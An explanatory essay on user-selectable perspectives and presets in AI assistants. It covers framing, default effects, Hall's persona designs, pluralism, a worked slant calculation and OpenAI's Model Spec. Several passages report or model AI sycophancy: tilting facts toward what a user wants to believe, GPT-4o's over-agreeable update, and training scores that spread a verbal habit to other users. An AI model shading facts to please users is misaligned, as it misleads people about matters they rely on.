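# User-selectable framing and perspectives in language model answers

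## What users can choose and how the choice reaches the model

User-selectable framing means that users of an AI assistant can choose, within limits, the perspective or style of its answers. Assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text a small piece at a time. Users can steer the answers by asking for a perspective in the conversation, saving standing instructions, or picking a preset style from a menu.

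Many questions have no single neutral answer, and a few companies' products now answer many of them. In October 2026 OpenAI reported more than 1.2 billion weekly users of ChatGPT, according to Search Engine Journal's *Timeline Of ChatGPT Updates & Key Events*. Letting each person choose a perspective would seem to give the company less control over how such questions are answered. But the company's influence may only shift to the default answer and the list of options, and people may choose answers that flatter them or shut out other views.

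### One question, three frames

A frame is what an answer selects, emphasises, names and puts first, which is separate from whether its individual claims are true. For example, an answer to "Should our city cap rents?" might draw on a few facts about existing rent controls. *The Effects of Rent Control Expansion on Tenants, Landlords, and Inequality* (Rebecca Diamond, Tim McQuade and Franklin Qian, 2019) found that San Francisco's 1994 extension of rent control reduced tenants' moves by 20 percent and kept more of them in the city. It also found that the affected landlords cut the supply of rental housing by 15 percent, by selling to owner-occupiers and redeveloping, and that this loss probably drove up market rents. Oregon and California both passed statewide caps in 2019 that exempt buildings less than 15 years old.

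Here are three invented answers that draw on this stock. With no perspective requested, an assistant might write:

> A rent cap helps current tenants at some cost to future ones. When San Francisco extended rent control in 1994, covered tenants moved 20 percent less and more of them stayed in the city. But their landlords cut the supply of rental housing by 15 percent, which probably raised rents for others. Oregon and California exempt buildings under 15 years old from their caps. Your answer will depend on whose housing costs you worry about most.

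From a free-market perspective:

> No. Price controls drive housing off the rental market. After San Francisco extended its controls in 1994, landlords sold or redeveloped their buildings, the supply of rental housing from covered landlords fell by 15 percent, and market rents probably rose. Existing tenants stayed in their homes longer, but at newcomers' expense. The city should let developers build instead.

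From a tenants' rights perspective:

> Yes. Rent stabilisation keeps people in their homes. After San Francisco widened its protections in 1994, covered tenants moved 20 percent less and more of them could stay in the city. Some landlords responded by selling or redeveloping, so the law needs to prevent that. Oregon and California exempt buildings under 15 years old from their rent caps, and your city can do the same.

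The answers differ in which facts they include. The free-market answer omits the exemption for newer buildings, which would weaken its case, and the tenants' rights answer omits both the 15 percent figure and the probable rise in market rents. Each opens with the finding that supports its position. They also differ in wording. The free-market answer calls the law a "price control" and treats a landlord's decision to sell as a predictable consequence, while the tenants' rights answer calls the law a "protection" and treats the decision to sell as a loophole. The free-market answer concludes no, the tenants' rights answer concludes yes, and the third concludes "it depends".

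Every statement about San Francisco in these answers agrees with the study, but a reader who saw only the tenants' rights answer would not learn the main drawback that the study found. Checking each claim separately would not reveal this omission. The boundary between frame and claim is also not always clear. "Price controls drive housing off the rental market" generalises from one city to all of them, which is a factual claim that could be wrong. An answer stating that San Francisco's landlords had kept every home on the rental market would be false, and the user's choice of perspective would not excuse it.

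The first answer also has a frame. It presents the question as a trade-off between two groups of tenants, mentions current tenants before future ones, gives landlords' own interests no weight, and makes no recommendation. This answer is an example of a default, which is how the model answers when neither the user nor the application's developer has specified a preference. The default's frame matters more than the others because people tend to keep whatever option applies if they do nothing, a tendency called the default effect.

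### From the choice to the answer

A requested perspective is a standpoint that a user explicitly asks the assistant to take. The simplest way to request one is to type it, as in "Answer from a tenants' rights perspective: should our city cap rents?" The application then assembles one long text, which normally contains the company's instructions, whatever the user has saved in the settings, the conversation so far and the new message. Given this text, the model computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. The software picks a piece, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The request changes those probabilities, making an opening about people's homes more likely and one about price controls less likely.

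Custom instructions work the same way, except that the user writes the text once and the application supplies it in every conversation. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, they apply to all chats immediately. OpenAI recommends that developers who want a similar effect in their own software use a system message, which is text that a developer places before the conversation.

The company writes the instructions for a preset personality, and the user sees only the preset's name on a menu. OpenAI published part of the instructions for its "Nerdy" preset in *Where the goblins came from* (2026), an account of a fault in its models. They began: "You are an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor to a human." OpenAI likens its presets to the personality a developer can define in a prompt in its developer guide, *Shaping your agent's personality*.

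A memory profile is a stored summary of facts and preferences from a user's earlier conversations. The application retrieves what seems relevant and adds it to the input, so a question about rent caps in June can reach the model along with a remark about an eviction notice from March. These layers can conflict. OpenAI warns on its help page for personalities that a saved memory or an instruction in the conversation may mute a preset's traits.

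The model draws its answer y from a probability distribution, p_θ(y | c, x), where θ is the model's parameters, fixed by training, x is the question, and c is the text before the question. All four routes for choosing a perspective change c and leave θ alone. The alternative is to train a separate model for each perspective, with parameters θ₁ for the free market, θ₂ for tenants' rights, and so on. Each model would need its own training examples and upkeep, and the company would have to decide in advance which perspectives to offer. With text, users can ask for any perspective they can describe and combine it with others.

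When the choice reaches the model as an instruction, its effect depends on steerability, meaning how reliably the model adopts the perspective it is told to take. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, acknowledged in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all* (2025) that custom instructions had not always worked as they should. A user might forbid em dashes and get them anyway, or define a personality that drifted as the conversation went on.

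Presets also involve some training. OpenAI teaches its models to follow personality instructions through reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rates the model's outputs and training makes the highly rated ones more common. The scoring for Nerdy happened to favour metaphors about goblins and gremlins. In 76.2 percent of the datasets that OpenAI audited, outputs with those words scored higher than outputs without them. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7 percent of the mentions of goblins, which works out at about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's traffic. During training, the words also became more common in answers without the Nerdy text, by nearly the same proportion. GPT-5.5, which never offered the preset, used them more than its predecessor did.

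This account shows how training for one group's setting can change the answers of people who never chose that setting, because all users share the same parameters θ. Separate models would not have this problem unless one model's outputs were used to train another. But this is one company's account of a harmless verbal habit, and it gives no reason to think a political slant would spread in the same way or to the same degree.

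### The settings, 2023 to 2026

ChatGPT first gained a saved setting of this kind on 20 July 2023, when OpenAI introduced custom instructions, according to Search Engine Journal. In August 2025, OpenAI added four presets with GPT-5: Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd. With GPT-5.1 in November 2025, it expanded the set to professional, friendly, candid, quirky, efficient, cynical and nerdy, in addition to the default. Simo justified the menu by citing OpenAI research suggesting that many people prefer simple, guided control to many settings or an open-ended box. She admitted that eight personalities could not cover human diversity. In the same release, OpenAI made GPT-5.1 Instant, ChatGPT's most-used model, warmer and more conversational by default, which also changed the manner of answers for people who hadn't chosen a setting.

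In December 2025 OpenAI added four finer controls to ChatGPT, for warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emoji. Users combine them with the "Base style and tone" menu above them, as TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new personality settings let you pick the vibe* explained. OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT* has examples of each control turned up and down. Reducing warmth should make an answer's tone more neutral without changing its length or completeness.

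During 2026 OpenAI reduced ChatGPT's menu of personalities and expanded its memory and custom instructions features. According to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), it withdrew the Nerdy personality on 17 March and moved that option's users to the default. On 5 May it began showing users which saved memories, past chats and custom instructions had informed a response, though it cautioned that the list might not include every factor. On 4 June it began rolling out memory that updates automatically, and by mid-June users with the feature could correct or delete the resulting summary. OpenAI's later release notes list an increase in the custom instructions limit for paying customers, from 1,500 to 5,000 characters, on 15 July, and an option to use memory and instructions in temporary chats on 27 August. On 11 September the company announced that it would retire custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT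 that users build with their own stored instructions, and move them to plugins.

By September 2026 the preset menu had the default and six other options, and the release notes up to 4 November mention no further change to it. OpenAI planned a larger change for December, when it would merge ChatGPT's "Chat" mode with "Work", a mode for completing tasks. It gave the merged version to a small group of subscribers first. TechRadar's *'Every bit of personality I worked hard to craft is completely gone'* reports that some of them complained of losing the manner they had cultivated. The evidence is a few posts on Reddit and X, and nobody has measured the effect, but the complaint is plausible because the same c can produce a different answer with a different θ.

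Claude has similar controls. Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's personalization features* lists account-wide instructions, project instructions, and styles. *Tailor Claude's responses to your personal style* lists the ready-made styles as Formal, Concise and Explanatory. Users can also create a style by describing it or by uploading a sample of their own writing for Claude to imitate. In August 2024, Google added "Gems" to Gemini, which are assistants that follow a user's written instructions. It added a page for saved preferences later that year. Its ready-made Gems were for jobs such as editing and career advice.

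### Tone on the menu, values in the blank box

The companies' menus offer settings for tone, such as whether an answer is formal or playful, brief or expansive, warm or dry. A setting for values would instead change which considerations count and how much, as the two perspectives on rent do. None of the presets just listed is named after a political, moral or religious standpoint, and OpenAI describes a personality as guiding only how ChatGPT communicates. Anyone who wants the tenants' rights answer has to request it in the conversation or in custom instructions. OpenAI Academy's *Customizing ChatGPT* (2025) invites users to specify "areas of focus" along with tone and level of detail, which comes close to inviting them to choose a frame, but they have to think of doing so themselves.

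Tone and frame overlap more than the menus suggest. OpenAI's sample answers for its presets sometimes differ only in manner, as when all seven answer yes to whether ants farm fungi. In another example, a user whose message has gone unanswered for an hour asks whether they are overthinking it. The Professional answer is that they probably are, while the Efficient answer is that an hour's silence is not unusual and that they can't conclude anything without more data. The default starts by reassuring them that such worries are normal. OpenAI chose these examples, and a model's verdict can vary between attempts even with identical input, so they prove little about how often presets change more than manner. But they make it hard to believe that a preset for manner never affects emphasis or conclusion. OpenAI also describes Candid as giving clear warnings about risks and gaps, which affects what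 an answer includes as well as its tone.

### Three ways to serve people who disagree

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three ways in which one model might serve people with different values. A values setting would provide one of these, steerable pluralism, in which the model can be directed to answer from any of a set of perspectives and its answer faithfully reflects the one chosen. A steerably pluralistic assistant would give the free-market and the tenants' rights answers equally well, each on request.

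Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, the range of opinions the public considers acceptable. An Overton-pluralist assistant puts the whole range of reasonable views into a single answer. It would give every user the free-market case, the tenants' case and perhaps a landlord's or a builder's. This avoids one-sidedness, but somebody has to decide which views are reasonable enough to include, and the answers get long.

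Under distributional pluralism, a model gives each answer about as often as a chosen population would. If 60 percent of a city's residents favoured a cap, a model that took a side each time would favour it in about 60 of every 100 answers. This is useful to a researcher who wants to simulate a survey, but a resident who asks once gets a side chosen at random, with odds that follow public opinion.

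The three can coexist in one product. A company could make an Overton answer the default and let users steer away from it. The invented default answer on rents is a small step toward this.

### Requests and guesses

Inferred personalization adapts an answer to what the system has guessed about the user, without the user requesting it. It is easy to confuse with a requested perspective because both can reach the model through memory. A user who says "Remember that I want the tenants' side of housing questions" has made a request, even though it is stored in memory. If the system instead infers from a conversation about an eviction notice that the user sympathises with tenants, and slants the next answer accordingly, it is guessing. The two answers could be identical, but the user who made the request knows about the slant and can withdraw the request, while the other user may assume the answer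 is the default.

The difference fades with time, since people forget what they once saved. Guesses are also becoming more effective. According to Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory*, the new memory's adherence to users' preferences was 71.3 percent in OpenAI's internal tests in 2026, up from 55.3 percent the year before. OpenAI was testing its own product, and adherence to a preference is not the same as a slanted answer, but the figures do mean that more of what memory holds now reaches the text users read.

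Inference can also lead to sycophancy, which takes two forms. Agreement sycophancy is excessive affirmation or flattery of the user, as when a landlord describes a weak legal challenge to a rent cap and the assistant calls it brilliant. Perspective sycophancy is excessive mirroring of the user's viewpoint in how information is presented, even without open agreement. For example, the same landlord asks the neutral question, "Should our city cap rents?", and gets the free-market answer because his memory profile mentions that he lets out flats. The answer doesn't praise him or endorse anything he has said, so a test that looks only for flattery would miss the sycophancy. If he had asked for the free-market case, the same answer would not be sycophantic, because the model would be following his instructions.

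A landlord who requests the free-market answer every time is practising selective exposure, the tendency to seek information that fits what one already believes, and the model is not at fault. If he meets mostly views like his own, and they reinforce one another, he is in an echo chamber. Simo acknowledged a version of this risk when she introduced the enlarged menu, writing that personalization would not be helpful if it only reinforced a person's worldview. A menu of tones gives him little ability to create an echo chamber. Custom instructions let him create one if he wants to, and a memory profile could create one without his asking.

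## Does choice remove the developer's influence or move it?

A user who asks for an answer about rent caps from a tenants' rights perspective makes a choice about framing that the developer would otherwise have made. The developer may still have influence, because most users may never ask for a perspective, and those who do may get an answer shaped by instructions the developer wrote.

Andy Hall, a political economist at Stanford, argues in *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* that companies should let people pick a model's political slant openly. He was responding to US federal guidance telling developers not to encode partisan judgements in a model's outputs unless the user prompts them or can readily see them. Hall discloses consulting income from Meta, which builds models, and a16z crypto, an investment firm.

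### The case for letting users pick

Set out in steps, the case for choice looks like this:

1. Any answer to a contested question has a frame, so no answer is fully neutral.
2. The frame must therefore come from somewhere: the developer, the system's guess about the user, or the user.
3. The user has the best claim to choose it, because the opinion at stake is the user's own.
4. Readers can allow for a frame they know about, and people who chose a frame know about it.
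5. So the user should choose, and should do so openly.

Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* calls true neutrality unattainable. It cites Stanford researchers who point out that training data contains biases, that users' interactions add political signals, and that a moderate position is still a position. Harrison (2025) notes in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that a cautious answer can also favour the status quo. A city that gets no recommendation on rent caps will probably keep the rules it has.

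But even if no answer is perfectly neutral, some are much less slanted than others. An answer that reports both the fall in tenants' moves and the fall in housing supply is closer to neutral than one that reports either alone. If a company can get close to neutral, it could reasonably give everyone that answer. Brookings recommends roughly this, with better safeguards and a shared industry standard for measuring bias. It opposes building partisan alternatives because it expects them to deepen polarization. Hall's own survey with Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer somewhat supports Brookings's position, since Democrats and Republicans both liked neutral answers best.

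Hall replies that companies won't stay neutral when a user presses for advice. His example is a user who asks whether the law should restrict gender-affirming medical care for minors, reads a balanced summary, and then asks what she, specifically, should think. The model could refuse to answer, but Hall expects few companies to accept that, because refusals are unpopular. It could search her history, find that she cares about trans inclusion, and give her the best case against restriction. She would then miss the data suggesting that some treatments may harm children, and the stricter guidelines in several European countries, without knowing that the system had picked a side for her. Or it could ask her which perspective she wants. In that case, Hall argues, she would choose the bias herself and know it was there.

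He distrusts guesses about what users want because people often ask political questions when they are ambivalent, angry or testing boundaries, which makes their history and tone poor evidence. He cites OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model so agreeable that the company withdrew the update within days and said it would rely less on inferred intent.

The fourth step holds for only some distortions. A declared frame helps readers correct for a lean, but it doesn't tell them what the answer omits. Someone who asks for the free-market answer on rents knows that it will argue against a cap, and can discount the "no" at the start. But they can't infer from the frame that Oregon exempts buildings less than 15 years old. They may suspect that something is missing, but they have to look elsewhere to find out what.

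Harrison also reports Hall's view of a related idea, separate models for different political views. Hall said that it "lowers the stakes", that no company would be seen as dictating values, and that users would feel less coerced. These benefits all concern how the arrangement looks to users, and a company could achieve them while still determining most of what people read.

### Hall's prototype and three designs

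Hall built a web app to show what an open choice might feel like. The user types a political question and first gets a "neutral" answer. Google's Gemini writes this answer from instructions that Hall based on the system prompts of Claude, Grok and OpenAI's models, which include guidance on political topics. The user can then pick an answer from a menu of ideological personas. Each persona is a different set of instructions to the same model, with recommended reading. Claude helped Hall write the personas. Hall calls the app a rough prototype and reports no data on how people use it.

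He also sketched three ways to put the choice into a real chatbot. In the first, the assistant answers normally, then offers a deeper analysis from an explicit political standpoint. This creates the least friction, but Hall doubts that it would solve the problem if few users accept the offer. In the second, the assistant shows answers from different standpoints side by side. Users can't miss the disagreement, but they may resent the extra reading, and somebody has to decide which two standpoints to show. The obvious pair on rents, a tenants' advocate and a free-market economist, would leave out a homeowner who objects to any new building nearby.

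In the third design, users choose a standpoint from a "persona marketplace" before they discuss politics. Hall considers it the most explicit design and the most cumbersome, since most conversations aren't political. He asks how often users would have to renew the choice, how they would remember what they had picked, and whether they would end up in echo chambers.

### Four decisions that stay with the developer

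According to the relocation argument, none of these designs removes the developer's influence. The developer still sets the default and decides which options to list, how to write each one, and when to offer the choice.

The default matters most if few people switch. In July 2025 a user asked Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, to name the biggest threat to Western civilization, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk called the response idiotic and promised to fix it. According to Brookings, he released a new version the next day that answered "sub-replacement fertility rates". The answer changed even though no user had changed a setting. The New Republic recounts that when Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised the model's political tilt as comparable to Grok's. Governments are interested in the default too. Boris Rapoport, a Kremlin official, told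 a congress of political consultants on 2 December 2026 that the state should build the ideology it wants to promote into AI as soon as possible, according to *Государство должно встраивать в ИИ идеологию, которую хочет продвигать* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Ведомости.

A developer could avoid having a default by withholding any answer to a political question until the user picks a standpoint, but it would then need a rule for which questions are political. "Should our city cap rents?" would qualify, but "Why has my rent gone up?" might not, even though any answer to it has to blame landlords, planning rules, interest rates or something else. A user with no view might also pick whatever comes first on the list. If the list includes "neutral", many users may choose that, and the developer's idea of neutrality would still shape their answers. A forced choice would reduce the default's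 influence on the questions it covers, but it would also interrupt the user, which Hall considers a serious drawback.

The developer's second decision is which perspectives to list. One reader of Hall's essay asked where the app's five perspectives, which include Libertarian and MAGA, had come from, and suggested adding Social Democrat, Green and "Old School Republican". A longer list would help, but someone would still have to choose what goes on it. The same reader also suggested a better option, which is to let people describe themselves in their own words, for example as socially progressive but economically conservative. This largely resolves the complaint about the list, and custom instructions already allow it.

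Letting users choose a perspective also makes the model's interpretation more important. If a user writes "economically conservative", the answer depends on whether the model takes that to mean low taxes, balanced budgets or protection for domestic industry. Before the 2025 Dutch parliamentary election, the country's data protection authority tested how well popular chatbots matched voters' opinions to parties. The chatbots vastly over-recommended two of the 15 parties and ignored the middle ground, according to Tech Policy Press' *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly*. Recommending a party is a different task from answering from a chosen perspective, but the result suggests that a model that accepts any self-description may still sort people into a few familiar types.

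The third decision is how to write each perspective. Hall warns that a respectful persona can easily become a caricature, and he proposes three ways to reduce the company's role. Political groups could help write their own personas, with the company disclosing the partnership. Any outside group could publish personas in a marketplace, though the company would then have to curate or rank them. Or the company could write the personas itself and base each on the published texts and speeches of a well-known politician, so that users could see where its ideas came from.

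In 2025, Brookings gave political quizzes to two chatbots from conservative social media companies, Gab's Arya and Truth Social's Truth Search. Arya took the conservative side on almost every question and rated Republicans 70 out of 100 and Democrats 20, but its responses varied across three attempts on 42.5 percent of the questions. Truth Search cited a handful of conservative outlets but scored on the left in both quizzes. Brookings attributes this to the underlying service, Perplexity, which draws on a wide range of internet sources. Brookings acknowledges that the quizzes are crude measures, and it tested products built for one audience rather than personas within a general assistant. But a group that writes instructions for someone else's model has the same limitation as Truth Social, because it controls the label and the text but not the system that interprets them.

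Some influence on a model's answers comes from neither the developer nor the user. Stanford APARC describes an experiment in which Hall and Sho Miyazaki created 36,300 synthetic voter profiles for Japan's Lower House election of 8 February 2026, varying gender, region and stated views on 12 policy issues. They asked five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to recommend a party for each profile. The models steered profiles with left-leaning views towards a single party. In *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*, Hall attributes this to the sources the models could reach. News organisations that scrutinise political claims increasingly block AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, while some campaign sites stay fully open. The models treat the campaign material as neutral data, and they avoid appearing biased so strongly that they often repeat its claims without evaluating them.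 Even if a voter had declared her views, the advice she got would still have depended on which websites allowed the crawlers.

The last of the four decisions is when to offer the choice. In Hall's first design, everyone reads the default answer before seeing the invitation, so the default may determine which facts seem central and which seem like partisan additions. Asking beforehand avoids this, but then users choose without knowing what is in dispute. In an interview with Fortune (2025), Sarah Cen, who worked on an MIT study of chatbots' answers about elections, favoured starting with a fairly generic answer and letting the conversation shape it. She thought the added friction could produce more understanding. Hall treats the timing as an open question for companies to test. They could measure what users learn as well as how long they stay.

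The relocation argument is therefore partly right. Free text removes most of the developer's power over the list, and outside authors can take over much of the writing. Control over the default and the timing is harder for the developer to give up, because the product has to do something before the user has said anything.

### How much influence is left

A hypothetical calculation shows how the effects of the default and a badly written option combine. Suppose answers about rent caps are scored from −1 (wholly in favour) to +1 (wholly against). The default answer scores +0.2. Users can switch to either of two options, which Hall calls lenses. The free-market lens scores +0.6, as it should. The tenants' lens should score −0.6, but the model dilutes it to −0.4. Users who switch split evenly between the two lenses.

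If 10 percent of users switch, the average slant of the answers people read is:

0.90 × 0.2 + 0.05 × (−0.4) + 0.05 × 0.6 = +0.19

If 60 percent switch, it is:

0.40 × 0.2 + 0.30 × (−0.4) + 0.30 × 0.6 = +0.14

If the tenants' lens had worked, the slants of the two groups of switchers would have cancelled out, and only the default would have contributed to the average. The faulty tenants' lens adds its error of 0.2 multiplied by the share of users who choose it. When 10 percent of users switch, the default contributes 0.18 to the remaining slant and the faulty lens contributes 0.01. When 60 percent switch, the default contributes 0.08 and the faulty lens 0.06.

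| Users who switch | Average slant | Due to the default | Due to the faulty lens | Average gap between two users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | +0.19 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.095 |
| 60% | +0.14 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| 100% | +0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

If s is the share who switch, the average slant is 0.2 − 0.1s, so it never falls below 0.1 however many people use the menu. When few people switch, a company that wants to reduce the average slant should work on its default. Once more than two-thirds switch, the faulty lens contributes more slant than the default. The default effect gives some reason to expect that real products are nearer the top of the table.

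The last column is the gap between the answers of two users picked at random. When nobody switches, everyone gets the same frame and the gap is zero. It rises to 0.095 when 10 percent switch and to 0.42 when 60 percent do, while the average slant falls. More switching therefore lessens the concern about the developer's influence but adds to the concern about echo chambers. Repairing the tenants' lens would sharpen this conflict, since with 60 percent switching it would cut the average slant from 0.14 to 0.08 but widen the gap from 0.42 to about 0.50.

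The average is also an imperfect measure of the developer's influence. If the 60 percent who switch favour the free-market lens by two to one, the average rises to +0.24, which is above the default, but users' choices caused the rise. A better measure is how far the average would move if the company changed its default. A shift of 0.1 in the default moves the average by 0.09 when 10 percent switch and by 0.04 when 60 percent do. By this measure, choice reduces the default's influence in proportion to the share of people who switch. This may still overstate the reduction, because people with firm views are probably the most likely to switch. Those who keep the default may be the undecided, whom a slanted default can sway most easily.

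### An adviser with two aims

In the calculation, every answer has a fixed slant. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) instead models an AI whose slant depends on who is asking, as in the quiet personalization that Hall opposes.

In one model, the AI knows more than the person about some fact that affects what the person should do, such as how much a rent cap would shrink the supply of rental housing. The person has a prior belief about that fact and a political preference that makes some answers more welcome than others. The AI's objective gives weight to both accuracy and the person's perceived welfare, so the AI has an incentive to tilt its advice towards what the person would like to believe.

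This toy version of the mathematics is invented for illustration and does not come from their paper. Let f be the true percentage by which a cap would cut supply, w the figure that would best suit the person's politics, and m the figure in the AI's message. The AI chooses m to minimise (m − f)² + k(m − w)², where k is the weight on pleasing the person. The solution is m = (f + kw)/(1 + k). If k is one quarter, then m = 0.8f + 0.2w.

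Suppose that the true loss averages 15 percent across cities like theirs, and that a tenant and a landlord both expect this figure. The tenant supports a cap and would like the loss to be zero, so the figures the AI gives her average 12 percent. The landlord opposes a cap and is satisfied with a loss of 15 percent, so the figures he gets average 15 percent. On average, the tenant's advice is 3 points too low and the landlord's is accurate, even though the AI puts the same weight on pleasing each of them.

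Egorov and Sonin arrive at the same pattern, which they contrast with the usual intuition about echo chambers. Political distortion is mildest when a person's preferences and prior beliefs coincide, and most consequential when they diverge. In the toy version, the AI gains little by tilting its answer if the person already welcomes the likely truth, and much more if the person wants one thing to be true but suspects another. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Siderius, in *AI and Social Media*, describe the more familiar mechanism, in which recommendations that maximise engagement create echo chambers and contribute to polarization. Both accounts can be right, because choosing which posts people see is different from shading the answer to a question.

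The landlord still loses some accuracy. If the true figure in his city is 25, he reads 23, because the message moves by only 0.8 points for each point the true figure moves. If he had hoped for and expected a loss of 30 where the truth was 15, he would have read 18. In the toy version, then, having wishes that match their beliefs protects people only when those beliefs are about right.

The harm also depends on whether readers know about the tilt. Egorov and Sonin's sophisticated readers filter out the predictable political part, but they still learn less than they would from a straight answer, because the messages vary less with the truth. In the toy version, a tenant who knows the formula can divide her message by 0.8 to recover f, but if vague wording blurs the message by 2 points, dividing increases the blur to 2.5. Readers who underestimate the incentive to accommodate them treat the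 accommodation as information. A trusting tenant would believe the figure is 12, and a trusting opponent of caps whose preferred figure was 30 would believe it is 18, so they would disagree by 6 points about a fact after receiving advice on it from the same AI. In the full model, this mistake causes political preferences to distort factual beliefs and produces polarization.

These results depend on several assumptions. The AI must gain something from the person's approval, because with k at zero it reports f. It must also know or infer the person's preferences. The person must be unable to fully check the fact independently, and Egorov and Sonin find that better-informed people get more informative and less tilted advice. The polarization result also requires readers to underestimate the tilt. The first assumption is plausible for a model trained on users' ratings, but how much weight the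 model gives approval is an empirical question. Egorov and Sonin propose measuring it by varying people's stated preferences and prior beliefs independently. In the toy version, if raising the preferred figure by 10 points raises the message by 2, an auditor can infer that the AI's responsiveness to the truth is 0.8 without knowing the truth about rents.

Egorov and Sonin's model gives qualified support to Hall's claim that a declared frame is easier to discount. A user who requests a perspective knows the answer is tilted, and so is closer to the model's sophisticated reader. But they also find that greater sophistication can worsen communication even as it improves interpretation, and a label can't restore information that the AI has left out.

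Other work disagrees about how bad the outcome would be. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a formal model by Kartik Chandra and colleagues in which a sycophantic chatbot can drive even an ideal Bayesian, someone who revises beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, into delusion. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiments, reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), the AI was measurably sycophantic, yet its advice on average moved people's choices away from their initial leanings. One possible explanation they give is that people who lean one way have usually neglected considerations on the other side, so any the AI mentions carry extra weight. Participants may also have adjusted for the sycophancy. AI use also improved accuracy on objective tasks, which is evidence that it did not merely add noise to people's choices. This suggests that a slanted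 answer can leave people better informed than no answer, which is compatible with Egorov and Sonin's prediction that people learn less, rather than nothing, from a tilted adviser.

### Mill's objection and the reply from autonomy

Hall ends his essay by appealing to a liberal tradition that includes John Stuart Mill. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill warned that a person who knows only his own side of a case knows little even of that, because someone who can't answer the opposing arguments has no good ground for preferring either opinion. A user who always asks for the tenants' rights answer may likewise have no reply to a neighbour who mentions the lost rental housing, even if every claim she reads is true and she chose the perspective knowingly.

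Mill's argument also counts against relying on a neutral default. He thought people should hear opposing arguments from those who believe them and defend them in earnest, not only from their own teachers, who reword the arguments and attach refutations. A default answer that gives the free-market case one careful sentence is much like the teacher's version. A free-market lens could present the case as its believers would, so a menu of lenses would serve Mill's purpose well if people used it to read views they oppose. Hall's side-by-side design comes closest to ensuring that they do.

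Defenders of autonomy reply that adults are entitled to decide what they read. Newspaper subscribers don't have to take a rival paper as well. A developer that insisted on showing the other side would also have to decide what that side was and how much space it deserved, and so would regain the influence that user choice was supposed to remove. Mill's objection concerns everything a person hears, not each answer, so a tenants' organiser who spends her days arguing with landlords may reasonably want help with her own case.

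This reply is convincing for requests that people make deliberately, but a system can respect someone's choice without supporting their judgement. Anderson and Pro, in *The Autonomy Paradox* (2026), argue that AI systems can make political participation easier while making people's judgement less independent, or can support reflection while making it harder to act on the result. They ask when AI supports a citizen's judgement and when it replaces it. By that distinction, a user who asks for the best arguments against a rent cap gets material to weigh, while one who asks a free-market persona how to vote delegates the judgement to the AI, even though both choose openly.

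Autonomy is also a weaker reason to follow a saved setting than to follow a request made in the conversation, because the user may have forgotten what she saved. If she has, she is no better able to discount the slant than if the system had guessed her preference.

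## What developers and governments have written about defaults and requested viewpoints

OpenAI's rules for its models and one part of the US government's policy on the language models it buys depend on whether the user asked for a viewpoint. Anthropic's guidance for Claude also distinguishes arguing a side on request from volunteering an opinion. Any rule that depends on a request is awkward to apply when a user has saved a perspective and then forgotten about it.

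These documents are evidence of what developers and governments intend, not of how models behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's rules as partly a target, usually set zero to three months ahead of what its models do. Training can lag behind a new rule or accidentally teach something that conflicts with it, and a model that gives the right answers in training may still behave differently in new situations. Users can cite a published rule when ChatGPT breaks it, but they can't infer from the rule alone how often that happens.

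### OpenAI's chain of command

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) assigns every instruction one of five levels of authority. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with higher authority. OpenAI calls this the chain of command.

| Level | Who can change the rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nobody | Don't help anyone build a biological weapon |
| System | OpenAI | Speak only in the selected preset voice |
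| Developer | The developer of the app | Discuss only cooking, in a recipe app |
| User | Users and developers, by explicit instruction | Take an objective point of view |
| Guideline | Users and developers, explicitly or through context | Avoid swearing |

The version of OpenAI's Model Spec discussed here is dated 27 October 2025. OpenAI revised the Spec in December 2025 and August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The company's summaries of those revisions are mostly about teenage users and false premises, and mention no change to the rules on viewpoints.

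In its March 2026 post, OpenAI divides these into hard rules, at the top two levels, and defaults, which users or developers can override. For framing, the important distinction is between the bottom two levels, user and guideline. Context alone can shift a guideline, so a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly permitted swearing. Objectivity and truthfulness are user-level defaults, which only an explicit instruction can override. OpenAI requires this so that these defaults do not "quietly drift based on vibes" and any shift is "transparent and legible".

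OpenAI's objective default varies with the kind of question. On factual matters, the model should favour the position with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions, it should generally describe laws, norms and cultural views without taking a stance, although it should state plainly that slavery and genocide are wrong. Where several views deserve a hearing, it should give the strongest arguments for each and divide its attention according to how widely each is accepted and how well the evidence supports it. These two measures can conflict, for example if a rent cap were popular with voters and unpopular with economists, and OpenAI gives no formula for weighing them. The company concedes that the principle may be controversial, because it keeps the model neutral on some matters that people consider morally wrong.

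### A one-sided request, level by level

Suppose that a user types into ChatGPT: "Write the tenants' rights case for capping rents in our city. Leave out the other side."

No hard rule forbids writing an essay from a viewpoint the user requests. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger thezvi lists a rule from an earlier version of the spec against facilitating the targeted manipulation of political views. That rule might apply if the user wanted messages tailored to the anxieties of wavering voters in one district, but it doesn't cover an ordinary essay.

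ChatGPT usually has no developer instructions to consider, because no outside company stands between OpenAI and the user, but another company's app might have them. If a city ran an information service and told the model always to present both sides, that instruction would outrank the user's, and she would get both sides even if she had asked for only one.

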